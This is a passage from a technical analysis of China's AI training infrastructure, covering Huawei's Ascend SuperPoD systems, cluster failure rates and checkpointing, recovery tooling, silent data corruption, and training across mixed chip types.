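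Performance would be hard to predict even if all the bandwidths were known. In *Making Protocol Effects Explicit*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the usual method, which estimates the time to send a message as a fixed start-up delay plus the message's size divided by the bandwidth. On a server with eight H200s, it underestimated the time for one common exchange by 39%, because it ignores congestion and the rules by which chips send and confirm data. Their study concerns inference, but training uses the same kind of exchange to average gradients.

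### For and against very large domains

The best argument for a large domain is wide expert parallelism, which spreads a model's experts over hundreds of chips. Each chip then holds and runs fewer experts, and the model can draw on the memory of the whole group, so it matters less that each chip is weak. The messages between chips are small, and according to Epoch AI, their speed depends more on how quickly a chip can send and receive them than on the bandwidth of any one link. Vendors also claim general gains. In China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026), a Lenovo manager put the improvement over ordinary servers at more than 30% but didn't say on what kind of work.

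The main argument against larger domains is that their benefit disappears if software can't keep traffic local. Data then repeatedly crosses the shared upper links, and congestion slows the entire group. Nvidia could build larger domains too, but it has less need to accept this problem because each of its chips does more work.

Large domains also need optical links, because copper cables can connect two cabinets at most, according to Xu. Optical modules are expensive and use a lot of power. Huawei says that in a 4,096-chip system with its next chip, the Ascend 960, it can replace 40,000 standard modules with 5,500 units mounted close to the chips and save over 550 kilowatts. That replaces nearly ten standard modules per chip and saves about 134 watts per chip. The chips' own power use comes on top of what the links use. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own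 demand outstrips supply* argues that the power needed to make up for weaker chips will make these systems much less competitive wherever customers can buy from Nvidia or AMD. Most Chinese customers can't, so they have to weigh the power bill against having less computing power.

Huawei's projections suggest some loss at scale. Xu said that an Atlas 950 SuperPoD would train models 17 times as fast as the 384-chip system. The SuperPoD has 21 times as many chips, so each 950DT would train about 20% more slowly than a 910C. Xu didn't name the model or the number format. The 950DT's lower 16-bit peak could explain the slower training, but if Huawei assumed FP8, where the 950DT has the higher peak, the loss must come from memory, the network or software.

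### Whether the Atlas 950 SuperPoD has shipped

Huawei planned to release the 8,192-chip system in the last quarter of 2026. In July it showed a 1,024-chip version, according to Yicai Global's *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC* (2026). That is the size of one UB-Mesh pod. In September Huawei said that Atlas 950 systems were already in large-scale commercial use, but gave no details. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* found no 8,192-chip version on the company's website and couldn't tell which systems customers were using. Some of those systems may contain the 950PR, since the 950DT wasn't due until the fourth quarter.

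A smaller version of the Atlas 950 is therefore probably in use, but there is no public confirmation that anyone has received the full version. Nobody has published results from training a large model on either version. Huawei said tests of the 950DT had gone well and that it expected many Chinese developers to begin training on it in 2027.

Huawei has described systems of two sizes for its next chip, the Ascend 960. In 2025 it announced an Atlas 960 SuperPoD with up to 15,488 chips for late 2027, and Tom's Hardware still gave that size when it reported on the 2026 roadmap. In September 2026 Huawei also presented a 4,096-chip system with a total FP8 peak of about 8 exaflops (8 million TFLOP/s). That matches the peak of the full Atlas 950 with half as many chips, which makes the network easier to build.

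### The largest Chinese clusters

Most clusters of 100,000 chips or more are still only announced or planned. In the table, "announced" means that a vendor has said it, "reported" means that journalists heard it from people who know about the plan, and "completed run" means that a developer has published details of a model it trained on the cluster. The table leaves out the cluster used for LongCat-2.0, a model from the delivery company Meituan. A later section covers that cluster.

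| Cluster | Chips | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800 | December 2024 | Completed run |
| MiniMax-01 | 1,500 to 2,500 H800 | 2025 | Completed run |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | About 6,000 Ascend 910B | 2025 | Completed run |
| Atlas 950 SuperCluster | Over 520,000 Ascend 950DT | Due late 2026 | Announced September 2025 |
| Atlas 960 SuperCluster | Over 1 million Ascend 960 | Due late 2027 | Announced September 2025 |
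| Sugon Dawning 8000 | 100,000, Chinese-made | Shown July 2026 | Announced |
| DeepSeek, Inner Mongolia | At least 160,000 Ascend 950DT | Not yet built | Reported September 2026 |
| Huawei SuperPoD cluster | Up to 100,000 Ascend | "Soon" | Announced September 2026 |

Companies don't publish everything they train, so larger runs may well have happened. For comparison, Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips, each faster than any chip in the table's completed runs except the H800, which is equally fast but has slower links.

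China Daily calls the Dawning 8000, from the server maker Sugon, the first domestically produced cluster of 100,000 cards, but does not say which chip the cluster uses or name any model trained on it. Huawei announced in 2025 that it would have a cluster of more than half a million chips in late 2026. In September 2026, it gave a maximum of 100,000 chips for its largest clusters, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*.

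Supply alone makes an Atlas 950 SuperCluster unrealistic for 2026, since it needs 524,288 950DTs and Epoch AI's estimates imply that Huawei will make about 320,000 this year. DeepSeek's order would take half of that output. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) reports that the cluster's timing depends on how many chips Huawei can produce, and that the chips would fill only part of a site meant to reach about a gigawatt.

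DeepSeek reportedly wants these chips for running its models and has no current plans to train on them. At 0.5 H100e each, the 160,000 chips would add about 80,000 H100e to a count of China's computing power, but nothing directly to its training capacity. They could still help training indirectly by freeing Nvidia chips, which DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still largely use for training, according to The Straits Times. For inference, DeepSeek could divide the chips into hundreds of separate groups, so they would never all have to work on the same step.

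## Failures and lost time in large clusters

More chips also mean more breakdowns. Because the chips exchange gradients at every step, one failed chip leaves thousands of healthy ones idle. The failed chip may also have held part of the model that no other chip stored. Engineers therefore usually stop the whole run, replace the faulty server and restart every chip from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters and the other values that training needs. The run loses the time this takes and any work done since the checkpoint.

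### How often a run stops

If chips fail independently and at the same average rate, interruptions become more frequent in proportion to the size of the cluster:

mean time between interruptions = mean time for one chip ÷ number of chips

The one-chip figure includes the chip's share of faults in servers, cables and software. The usual baseline is Meta's training of Llama 3 405B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the model, lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, on 16,384 H100s:

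1,296 hours ÷ 419 ≈ 3.093 hours between interruptions

3.093 hours × 16,384 chips ≈ 50,700 hours, or 5.8 years, for one chip

50,700 hours ÷ 50,000 chips ≈ 1 hour

At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 50,000 chips would stop about once an hour. (The often-quoted figure of 2.78 hours between interruptions for Llama 3 also includes 47 planned interruptions.) Faults in the GPUs and their memory caused 268 of the 419 interruptions, software caused 56, and network switches and cables caused 35. Most of the rest came from other server parts and unplanned maintenance.

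Reported failure rates vary considerably. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records 17 failures in 55 days on 504 Nvidia GPUs, or an average of 4.5 years between failures per chip, which is close to Meta's figure. But *TrainMover* (2024) cites another Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 GPUs, or 0.9 years per chip.

Failures aren't really independent either. *AIReSim* (2026), which describes a simulator of cluster reliability, notes that many recur in the same servers. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), which covers a small Chinese model, also found that some servers kept failing, even after repairs. The model's developers kept these servers out of large runs, which together with other measures reportedly cut the daily hardware failure rate from 2% to 0.1% on a cluster of thousands of GPUs. If those rates are per server, the cluster went from about five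 times Llama 3's failure rate to about a quarter of it.

### Checkpoints and lost time

Saving checkpoints often takes time away from training, but saving them rarely means repeating more work after each failure. On average a failure comes halfway between two checkpoints, so:

lost share ≈ C ÷ T + T ÷ 2M + R ÷ M

Here C is the time for which a checkpoint halts training, T the time between checkpoints, M the mean time between interruptions and R the time it takes to recover from one. The loss is smallest when the first two terms are equal, which gives a formula that John Young published in 1974:

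T = √(2 × C × M)

Suppose that a checkpoint halts training for one minute and that recovery takes ten. At Llama 3's failure rate:

| | 16,384 chips | 50,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Time between interruptions | 186 minutes | 61 minutes |
| Best time between checkpoints | 19 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Time lost to saving checkpoints | 5.2% | 9.1% |
| Time lost to repeated work | 5.2% | 9.1% |
| Time lost to recovery | 5.4% | 16.4% |
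| Total | 16% | 35% |

The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that recovery takes no longer in the larger cluster. Adding the three losses also overstates the larger total by about two percentage points, because a cluster doesn't save checkpoints while it is recovering. Meta did better than the example, spending more than 90% of its time on useful training, so its checkpoints or restarts must have been faster.

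Speed of recovery matters more as clusters grow. The table shows the total loss for other assumptions:

| Checkpoint halts training for | Recovery takes | 16,384 chips | 50,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10 minutes | 16% | 35% | 59% |
| 1 minute | 2 minutes | 11% | 21% | 32% |
| 3 seconds | 10 minutes | 8% | 20% | 39% |
| 3 seconds | 2 minutes | 3% | 7% | 12% |

With good software, a cluster of 100,000 chips could lose less time than Llama 3's cluster would under the slower assumptions. But if each recovery took an hour, a 50,000-chip cluster would make almost no progress.

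Developers using weaker chips lose more time to failures because they need more chips. If four H20s replace each H800 and every chip fails as often as Meta's H100s did, replacing DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s raises the share of time lost from about 4% to 10% under the slower assumptions. Replacing 16,384 H800s raises it from 16% to about 40%. Failures therefore cause modest losses at the size of most published Chinese runs, but could cause large ones in a frontier run on H20s.

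### Why recovery takes so long

Before a run can restart, engineers or their software have to find the faulty part. This is usually quick when the system produces an error message. In ByteDance's clusters, detecting such a fault takes about a minute and locating it takes 2 to 15 minutes, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Sometimes, though, a job hangs, meaning it stops making progress without an error message. Nvidia's communication software can wait 30 or 60 minutes before it reports a problem, and ByteDance's engineers once needed more than an hour and a half to diagnose a hang by hand.

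Restarting takes time too. *FFTrainer* (2025), a study of faster recovery, reports that the chips have to re-establish their communication groups, and that this took 1,000 seconds in one case with 2,048 GPUs. Replacement servers must also copy hundreds of gigabytes per GPU. The chips can load the model only after the network is ready, so some of these delays happen one after another.

### ByteDance's recovery system

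ByteDance built a system called ByteRobust to shorten each of these stages. It checks GPUs every 10 seconds and network parts every 30. If a check points clearly to one server, ByteRobust removes it and brings in a spare that already has its software installed. If tests find nothing wrong, it restarts the job, and if the job fails again, it undoes recent changes to the training code.

When a job hangs, ByteRobust compares what the processes on different servers are doing. Most are waiting at the same point, so it looks for the servers that aren't and removes the whole group they belong to. In a job on 9,600 GPUs, this can mean removing eight servers when only one or two are faulty. ByteDance accepts the waste because a longer search would leave thousands of other GPUs idle.

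ByteRobust also copies checkpoints into the memory of other servers while the GPUs are training, so a single fault is unlikely to destroy both copies. In tests on 16,384 Nvidia L20s, saving a checkpoint at every step slowed training by less than 1%. Restarting after a change to the code took 65 seconds, compared with 768 for the usual method of resubmitting the whole job.

Wan and colleagues report that up to 97% of elapsed time was productive in a three-month run on 9,600 Hopper GPUs. The GPUs had 80 GB of memory each, so they were not H20s. The model was dense and had more than 70 billion parameters. A one-month run of a mixture-of-experts model on the same cluster had a lower productive share because its custom code needed more fixes and restarts.

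The 97% has no baseline, because ByteDance compared individual parts of ByteRobust with older methods but didn't publish the productive share of a similar run without the system. Reliable hardware may also explain some of the result. The dense run had 175 recorded incidents, 20 of which were deliberate changes to the code or data. The rest amount to about one unplanned incident every 14 hours. For each chip, that is about one every 15 years, an interval more than twice as long as in Llama 3's training run.

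Losing 3% of the time over three months works out to about 22 minutes per incident. With the same loss per incident and the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 50,000 chips would lose about 14% of its time. Engineers used some of the stops to install faster code, which made up for the time lost in those stops. By the end of the runs, MFU had risen by 25% for the dense model and 58% for the mixture-of-experts model.

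### LongCat-Flash's 98.48%

Meituan claims an even better result for LongCat-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with 560 billion parameters. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) gives an availability (another name for goodput) of 98.48% for a 30-day run on "tens of thousands of accelerators". Each checkpoint halted training for two to four seconds, and recovery took less than ten minutes. Software handled all 20 faults without manual help.

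Twenty faults is a surprisingly low number. At Llama 3's rate, 20,000 chips would have had about 280 interruptions in 30 days. Meituan's chips may have been much more reliable, or its engineers may have removed weak servers beforehand. It is also possible that the 20 faults exclude some kinds of interruption, or that much of the run used fewer chips. Meituan gives no earlier availability figure with which to compare the 98.48%. (For a later model, LongCat-2.0, it claims that training never had to roll back to an earlier checkpoint.)

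| Run | Chips | Unplanned interruptions | Time between them | Implied time per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 H100 | 419 in 54 days | 3.1 hours | 5.8 years |
| ByteDance, dense model | 9,600 Hopper | 155 in about 90 days | 14 hours | 15 years |
| ByteDance, mixture of experts | 9,600 Hopper | 94 in about 30 days | 7.7 hours | 8.4 years |
| LongCat-Flash | 20,000 or more, type unknown | 20 in 30 days | 36 hours | 82 years or more |

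Meituan names the H800 as a chip it uses for inference but doesn't name the training chips. Training 27 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 62 TFLOP/s per chip over 20,000 chips and 30 days. This is less than a fifth of what DeepSeek got from its H800s but close to the 57 TFLOP/s that Huawei got from the Ascend 910B. Training also used less than 60 GB of memory per chip, which would fit in the 910B's 64 GB. These figures are consistent with the 910B, but an H20 could also match them.

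*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports a goodput of 93% for Gemini 2.5, which Google trained on several groups of 8,960 of its own chips in more than one data centre. The claim of 98.48% on tens of thousands of chips is therefore exceptional, unless the two companies count lost time differently.

### What Huawei has published

Huawei's reliability figures for its UB-Mesh network design are estimates. Liao and colleagues added up the expected failures of cables and switches in a system of about 8,000 chips and compared UB-Mesh with a conventional switched network:

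| | UB-Mesh | Conventional network |
|---|---|---|
| Optical link failures per year | 1.55 | 574 |
| All network failures per year | 89 | 633 |
| Time between network failures | 98.5 hours | 13.8 hours |
| Availability with 75-minute repairs | 98.8% | 91.6% |

Availability is the time between failures divided by the sum of that time and the repair time. It doesn't count work that has to be repeated after a failure. The UB-Mesh estimate covers only the network, so it also leaves out chip and server failures. Chip failures were the main problem for Meta. Switching from the conventional network to UB-Mesh cuts network failures by 86%, but it would cut total interruptions by only about 28% if the chips, servers and software failed as often as Meta's.

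The conventional network in this comparison also looks unusually prone to failure. Meta's switches and cables caused 35 interruptions in 54 days. For a cluster half the size, that would be one every 74 hours, compared with every 13.8 hours for the conventional network. Part of the difference is that Huawei's comparison network needs a great many optical links, and a failed link doesn't always stop a run.

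Huawei says its monitoring tools can find a network fault in 10 minutes and move the affected work within another 3 minutes. Repairs that fast would raise UB-Mesh's availability to 99.78%. But by the same formula, they would raise the conventional network's availability to about 98.5%, so most of UB-Mesh's advantage would disappear.

The estimate may not apply to the Atlas 950 SuperPoD either, because its optical links between cabinets would probably fail more often than UB-Mesh's electrical cables.

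There appears to be no independent, published measurement of how often Ascend chips fail in large training runs. The closest evidence is *L4* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study with co-authors from Huawei Cloud. It examined 428 failures between May 2023 and April 2024 on an unnamed company's platform, which has both GPUs and NPUs and supports Huawei's CANN software. The jobs used 941 accelerators on average. Hardware was the most common cause of failure, and network faults were the most common kind of hardware fault. But the study doesn't disclose the exact shares or give a failure rate per chip, so it can't show whether Ascend is more or less reliable than Nvidia.

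The Shenzhen institute's 64-chip stability test is too small to show how often large clusters fail. *SLAI T-Rex* reports 800 training steps without a skipped step or invalid result, but at Llama 3's per-chip failure rate, 64 chips would run for about a month between interruptions.

New hardware often starts out unreliable and improves as operators learn to manage it. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of recently introduced accelerators but doesn't name their make. The longest uninterrupted job on 1,440 to 2,048 chips lasted 24 hours in March 2025 and 80 hours in July. These are maximums, so the average time between failures was shorter. At Llama 3's failure rate, 2,048 chips would average about 25 hours between failures, so even the cluster's longest job in March was no longer than Llama 3's average.

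### Slow chips and faulty links

A chip that slows down can waste more time than one that fails, because the whole run continues at the slow chip's pace. Overheating can cause this, since chips lower their speed when they get hot. Meta found that its whole cluster ran 1% to 2% slower in the midday heat.

Finding a slow chip is hard because all the others slow down with it. ByteRobust compares the processes on different servers every 10 seconds and flags the group most out of step. After five rounds, it removes the group flagged most often. In other clusters, slowdowns have gone unresolved for much longer. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software, cites a finding that slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average. *TrainMover* cites a finding that congestion and competing tasks slow training by about 35% on average when they occur.

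Measures of productive time such as ByteDance's and Meituan's can miss these losses, because a run at half speed is still making progress. The slowdown does show up in MFU if the developer averages it over the whole run. Multiplying a high availability figure by an MFU from a short test without slow chips would overstate delivered throughput.

Network faults can also slow training. Long, fast links need optical modules, which turn electrical signals into light and back. A worn laser or dirty connector can corrupt data, which the chips then have to send again. It can also make a link "flap", or repeatedly drop out and return. Because flapping links often recover on their own, ByteRobust waits for more than one network alert before it removes a server.

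Estimates of how often links fail vary widely. In an example from *MCCL*, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs whose links each last five years on average would have its first failure within half an hour. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports a much lower rate at Alibaba, where 0.057% of the links between servers and switches failed each month. At that rate, 100,000 links would have a failure about every 13 hours.

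Huawei's large SuperPoDs need many more optical modules than an ordinary eight-chip server, so each module's failure rate matters more. Spare routes can limit the effect of a failure. Google, for example, connects groups of chips with optical switches and can route around a failed group instead of waiting for its repair.

### Silent data corruption

Sometimes a chip produces a wrong result without any error message, which is called silent data corruption. A manufacturing defect may be the cause, and the fault may appear only at certain temperatures or with certain inputs. Because the chips average their gradients, one wrong value can spread to every copy of the model in a single step. A large error may make the loss (the measure of prediction error that training tries to reduce) jump or become invalid. A small error can go unnoticed, and the checkpoints saved after it will contain the damage.

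Meta attributed only 6 of Llama 3's 419 interruptions to silent data corruption, but that count includes only the cases Meta caught. Wan and colleagues found that Nvidia's diagnostic tool identified 70% of the faulty machines in ByteDance's clusters. Tracing one such fault took more than eight hours of testing. In ByteDance's two production runs, resolving an invalid loss took 71 minutes on average, compared with 10 seconds for an ordinary GPU memory error.

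Deterministic computation makes these errors easier to detect. A deterministic program gives the same result, down to the last bit, whenever it runs on the same input, so any difference between two runs points to a fault. Training software isn't normally deterministic because the order in which a chip adds numbers can vary, and rounding makes the order matter. In BF16, for example, 256 + 1 gives 256 because the format has too few digits for 257. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, but adding the two 1s together first gives 258.

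Meituan made all of LongCat-Flash's training operations deterministic. To detect corruption during training, the chips repeated part of the backward pass of attention, the operation Meituan found most sensitive to it, and compared the two results. Engineers could choose how often to run this check. More frequent checks catch more errors but take more computing time.

Fixing the order of additions can slow training considerably. The standard deterministic version of one operation was up to 50 times slower than the ordinary one until Meituan rewrote it to run equally fast. Meituan's deterministic kernel for the attention step runs at 95% of the ordinary version's speed. Huawei's UB-Mesh design addresses part of the problem in hardware, with a separate processor that combines data from different chips in a fixed order.

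Repeating a calculation on the same chip finds errors that come and go, but a chip that makes the same mistake every time will pass. Finding that kind of fault requires comparing chips. When other tests don't find the fault, ByteDance divides its servers into groups and runs a smaller version of the training job on each group. In an example with 24 servers, numbered 0 to 23, it first tests six groups of four neighbors and finds a fault among servers 12 to 15. It then regroups the servers by their remainder after division by six, and the group with servers 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only server 13 was in both failing groups, so ByteDance removes it and restarts the run.

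## Using different kinds of chip together

A Chinese company that owns H800s, H20s and Ascends can't simply join them into one large cluster. Cunningham (2026) points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that chips from different makers use different software, communication systems and number formats, and that there is little public evidence of anyone training a single model across several makers' chips. A mixed fleet is more useful when each kind of chip is used for a different task.

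### Why mixed chips are hard to synchronize

Chips in a training run exchange data at every step, using a library supplied by their maker. Nvidia's library, NCCL, is incompatible with Huawei's, HCCL. The simplest workaround is to send the data from one chip to its server's ordinary processor, over the network to the other server's processor, and then to the other chip. *H2* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster route, built at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, that cut the average delay to about a tenth by having the network cards read and write the chips' memory directly.

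The 910C lacks the FP8 number format, so a run that combines it with H800s must either do without FP8 or use different formats in different layers. Every operation also needs a fast kernel on each type of chip, because one slow kernel holds up the whole step. The chips' memory sizes differ too, which limits how engineers can divide the model.

Two chips that use the same number format can still give slightly different results, because they add numbers in different orders. Tang and colleagues trained a model with 20 billion parameters for 300 steps on each of four chip types and compared the loss with the loss on an Nvidia A100. The average difference ranged from 0.4% to 1.2%, within the team's limit of 1.5%. But a full training run has many thousands of steps, so small errors have much longer to build up.

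### A pipeline with fast and slow chips

Pipeline parallelism is the easiest way to combine different chips, because each type can hold its own layers. Suppose two servers share a model with 60 layers. For each sequence of text, the fast server needs 10 milliseconds per layer for the forward and backward passes together, and the slow one needs 20. (The speeds are invented.) Ignoring the time to fill and empty the pipeline:

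| Set-up | Fast server works for | Slow server works for | Time per sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast server alone, 60 layers | 600 ms | – | 600 ms |
| Equal split, 30 and 30 | 300 ms | 600 ms | 600 ms |
| Proportional split, 40 and 20 | 400 ms | 400 ms | 400 ms |
| Fast server has room for only 34 layers | 340 ms | 520 ms | 520 ms |

With the layers split equally, the fast server is idle half the time, and the two servers together are no faster than the fast one alone, so the slow server adds only memory. A proportional split keeps both busy and makes training 1.5 times as fast, but the fast server then has to hold twice as many layers as the slow one. If its memory is too small for that, much of the gain is lost.

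A slow link between the servers adds to these times. If each sequence has 4,096 tokens and each layer is 8,192 numbers wide, the first server sends the second about 67 MB per sequence and later gets the same amount back. Each transfer takes about 3 milliseconds at 200 gigabits per second (Gb/s) and 21 milliseconds at 25 Gb/s. If both servers wait for the transfers, the 25 Gb/s link lengthens the 400 milliseconds to 443, or by 11%. Good software can avoid nearly all of this delay by computing on other sequences during the transfers. Below about 1.3 Gb/s, however, each transfer takes longer than the computation, so the link limits the training speed.

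Each server could instead run the whole model on its own share of the text, with the fast server processing two sequences for every one the slow server does. This balances the work more finely, but the servers would have to exchange gradients for the whole model at every step. A typical model of this shape has about 48 billion parameters, so its 16-bit gradients would take 31 seconds to cross a 25 Gb/s link.

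### Experiments across makers

Xu, Huang and colleagues (*HETHUB*, 2024) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 128 AMD chips and 640 chips of an unnamed type ("accelerator A"). A 25 Gb/s network connected the two groups, and each group ran some of the model's layers. Giving the faster chips more layers, instead of dividing the layers equally, cut the time per iteration from 507 to 412 milliseconds.

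Running separately, the AMD chips delivered 93.8 TFLOP/s each and the accelerator A chips 48.1. The mixed cluster averaged 51.1 per chip, or 92% of what the two groups would have delivered separately. Most of the chips were accelerator A, so the 92% figure makes mixing look more efficient than it was. Adding the AMD chips to the 640 accelerator A chips gained only about 71% of the throughput the AMD chips could deliver by themselves.

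The paper's headline efficiency of 97.49% comes from a different pairing: AMD chips with "accelerator C". Xu and colleagues mention that accelerator C uses HCCL, so it is probably a Huawei Ascend. Accelerator C reached an MFU of 35.3% on its own, and the mixed cluster reached 35.0%.

Tang and colleagues combined up to four chip types from different makers to train a dense model with 100 billion parameters. They first tested 256 chips of each type separately. The last column below is calculated at 6 operations per parameter per token.

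| Chip | 16-bit peak compared with an A100 | Memory | Tokens per second per chip | TFLOP/s per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% to 100% | 96 GB | 136.9 | 82 |
| B | 50% to 100% | 64 GB | 143.7 | 86 |
| C | Under 50% | 32 GB | 46.2 | 28 |
| D | 150% to 200% | 32 GB | 99.5 | 60 |

Chip D has the highest rated speed but was slower than A and B, with an MFU of about 10% to 13%. Its memory was too small for the model, so the engineers had to keep part of the data in the host server and split each layer across eight chips. Assigning layers to chips by rated speed would have overloaded D. Tang and colleagues' software instead measures each chip on the actual model before assigning layers.

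These are useful training results for chips outside the Nvidia family, but Tang and colleagues don't name the makers, so the figures can't be matched to Cambricon, Kunlunxin, Moore Threads, MetaX, Hygon or T-Head. Some may be for Huawei chips. Chips A and B delivered more than the 57 TFLOP/s per chip that Huawei achieved in its Pangu Ultra MoE run, though on an easier dense model and with far fewer chips.

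In the mixed runs, efficiency depended heavily on batch size. The table compares each cluster's speed with the combined speed of its groups when they trained separately.

| Mixed cluster | Batch of 2 million tokens | Batch enlarged with the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 768 chips, types A, B and C | 90% | 109% |
| 1,024 chips, all four types | 77% | 104% |

Results above 100% are possible because the separate groups ran inefficiently. Chips in the early stages of a pipeline need the most memory, since they hold intermediate values the longest. The software assigned those stages to chip A, which has the most memory. In a mix of A and B, chip B therefore no longer had to discard values to save space and recompute them later.

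With the smaller batch, adding the 256 type D chips gave the cluster only 38% of the speed those chips reached on their own, compared with 89% with the larger batch. Not all of this loss comes from mixing chips, since a uniform cluster also loses efficiency when it grows while the batch size stays the same.

In another test, on 1,408 chips of types A and B, dividing the layers equally lengthened each step by 26%, and sending data between the chip types through the servers' ordinary processors lengthened it by 10%. As in the example above, a poor division of layers slowed training more than a slow link did.

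### Planning a mixed run

Engineers also have to choose how to divide the work, and mixing chips gives them many more options. In *Tangram*, Tao, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) estimate that adding a second GPU type increases the number of possible plans for a 512-GPU cluster by a factor of 10¹³. To limit the options, planning programs leave out some techniques, and their plans can be worse than those from a program designed for identical GPUs. Tao and colleagues' program groups similar GPUs into "islands", plans each island separately and joins them in a pipeline. Its plans trained models up to 2.3 times as fast as those from two earlier programs for mixed GPUs.

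Tangram is meant for clusters that become more varied as their owners buy newer GPUs. Faster plans don't solve the harder problem of joining chips with incompatible software.

Mixing chips can be inefficient even when they come from the same maker. Huawei sells several versions of the 910B, including the 910B2, with a peak of 376 TFLOP/s and 64 GB of memory, and the 910B4, with 280 TFLOP/s and 32 GB. *ETH* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that existing planners, which balance the work by moving layers, left up to 32% of the computing power idle in a mix of 910B2s and 910B3s. Some chips lacked the memory for more layers. Moving layers is also a coarse way to balance work, since adding one layer to a stage of five raises that stage's work by 20%.

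Yu and colleagues' system, ETH, also gives each pipeline a different amount of text. A batch contains far more sequences than a model has layers, so dividing up the sequences can split the work much more precisely. In tests on up to 1,024 chips, ETH trained models up to twice as fast as earlier systems. The chips have to exchange gradients between pipelines that differ from one another, which is easier when all the chips use the same maker's communication library.

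### Ling: different chips in turn

The HETHUB and H2 experiments measured training speed, and neither produced a finished model. Ant Group finished its Ling-Plus model using five kinds of chip, but used them in turn. *Every FLOP Counts* describes moving the training from one platform to another, which means saving a checkpoint on one kind of chip and continuing from it on the next. With this method, the chips don't have to match each other's speed, and each cluster can use its chip maker's software.

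The loss still developed differently after the run moved between platforms, even though Ant's engineers had checked beforehand that basic operations gave matching results on both. They traced the difference to how the training frameworks split layers among chips, calculated a term that keeps the experts evenly used, and passed gradients through the router. Each error looked negligible in a short test but added up over many steps. The engineers eventually had to make the whole forward and backward pass match on both platforms.

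Ant published almost identical scores for versions of Ling-Plus associated with two of its chip types, device A and device D. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, for example, they scored 82.3% and 82.5%. Device A's specifications (a peak of 370 TFLOP/s, 64 GB of memory and no FP8) closely match those of a 910B2, and device D's match those of an H100 or H800.

Ant also used a method called EDiT, which requires less synchronization. Groups of chips train separately and periodically average their parameters, and a faster group can complete more steps between rounds of averaging. In principle, this could let different kinds of chip train the same model at the same time. But the groups' copies of the model diverge between rounds, which can reduce how much the model learns from each token.

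### Dividing the work by stage

Most of a developer's computing doesn't have to happen in one synchronized run. Cunningham estimates that the final pre-training run may use a fifth or less of the computing power used to develop a model. The rest goes to testing designs and data on smaller models, extending the length of text a model can handle, and post-training. Developers can run much of this as separate jobs, each on one kind of chip.

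Cunningham suggests keeping large, uniform Ascend clusters for the main training run and using other Chinese chips for experiments, evaluation, fine-tuning and inference. The supply of these other chips is considerable, and Cunningham estimates 142,000 from Cambricon alone in 2025.

Evaluation moves easily between chips, because it only requires running a finished checkpoint. Ant's evaluation system gave results that differed by less than 0.5% on average between clusters. Generating synthetic training data is similarly easy to move. Experiments are less portable. A test of which data improves a model should give much the same result on any chip, but a test of training speed or of a new number format is valid only for the type of chip it ran on.

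### Why rollouts suit weaker chips

Reinforcement learning is easier to split across different kinds of chip than pre-training. In one part, the model generates rollouts, which are attempts at a task that a program or another model then scores. In the other, a group of chips called the trainer uses the scored rollouts to update the model. Rollouts are a form of inference, so they can run on separate groups of chips, of different types and in different cities. If one of these chips fails, only the rollouts it was working on are lost.

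Rollouts also take up most of the time in modern reinforcement learning, according to Cunningham. Training on a token takes three times as much arithmetic as generating it, but chips generate text at a much lower share of their peak speed. If training reaches 35% of peak and generation 5%, for example, generation takes 70% of the chips' time. Generation's share of the time depends on the model, the length of the answers and how many answers the chips can generate at once.

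The H20's fast memory makes it much better at generating text than at training. In Ant's tests with the small Ling-Lite model, a single device E, which matches the H20, generated 5,869 tokens per second, compared with 5,451 for a device C, which has more than twice the peak computing speed.

*AReaL-Hex* (2025) compared H20s and H800s on the two parts of reinforcement learning, generating text (rollouts) and training on it, using rental prices of $1.85 an hour for the H20 and $5.28 for the H800. Per dollar, the H20 generated 2.72 times as much text as the H800, while the H800 did 3.12 times as much training as the H20. These figures imply that one H20 generated text about 95% as fast as one H800, and that one H800 trained about 8.9 times as fast as one H20.

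The training ratio is surprisingly high, since the H800's rated speed is only 6.7 times the H20's. The training ratio is also far above the estimate of about four for large mixture-of-experts models. The H20 set-up may have been poorly tuned. *AReaL-Hex* also reports that training on five times as many H20s couldn't match the H800s, and treats this as a scaling problem. But five H20s have only 75% of one H800's peak speed, so they would probably have fallen short even with perfect scaling.

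The mixed set-up in *AReaL-Hex* had 24 H800s and 24 H20s. The H20s count as 3.6 H100-equivalents, but they would generate rollouts about as fast as 23 H800s. The advantage would be much smaller for a model like DeepSeek-V3, as with other inference.

*StreamRL* (2025) tested the same division across two data centres. It ran the rollouts for a 7-billion-parameter model on 32 H20s in a cloud cluster and kept the trainer on H800s elsewhere. Throughput per unit of hardware cost was 23% to 31% higher than when everything ran in one data centre. *RollArt* (2025) describes pairing H800 trainers with H20 rollouts as typical for training AI agents.

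According to a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company had been allocated roughly 16,000 Huawei accelerators. Cunningham estimates that DeepSeek could run its current inference and much of its post-training on these chips, but the estimate doesn't show how DeepSeek actually uses them.

### Where the division breaks down

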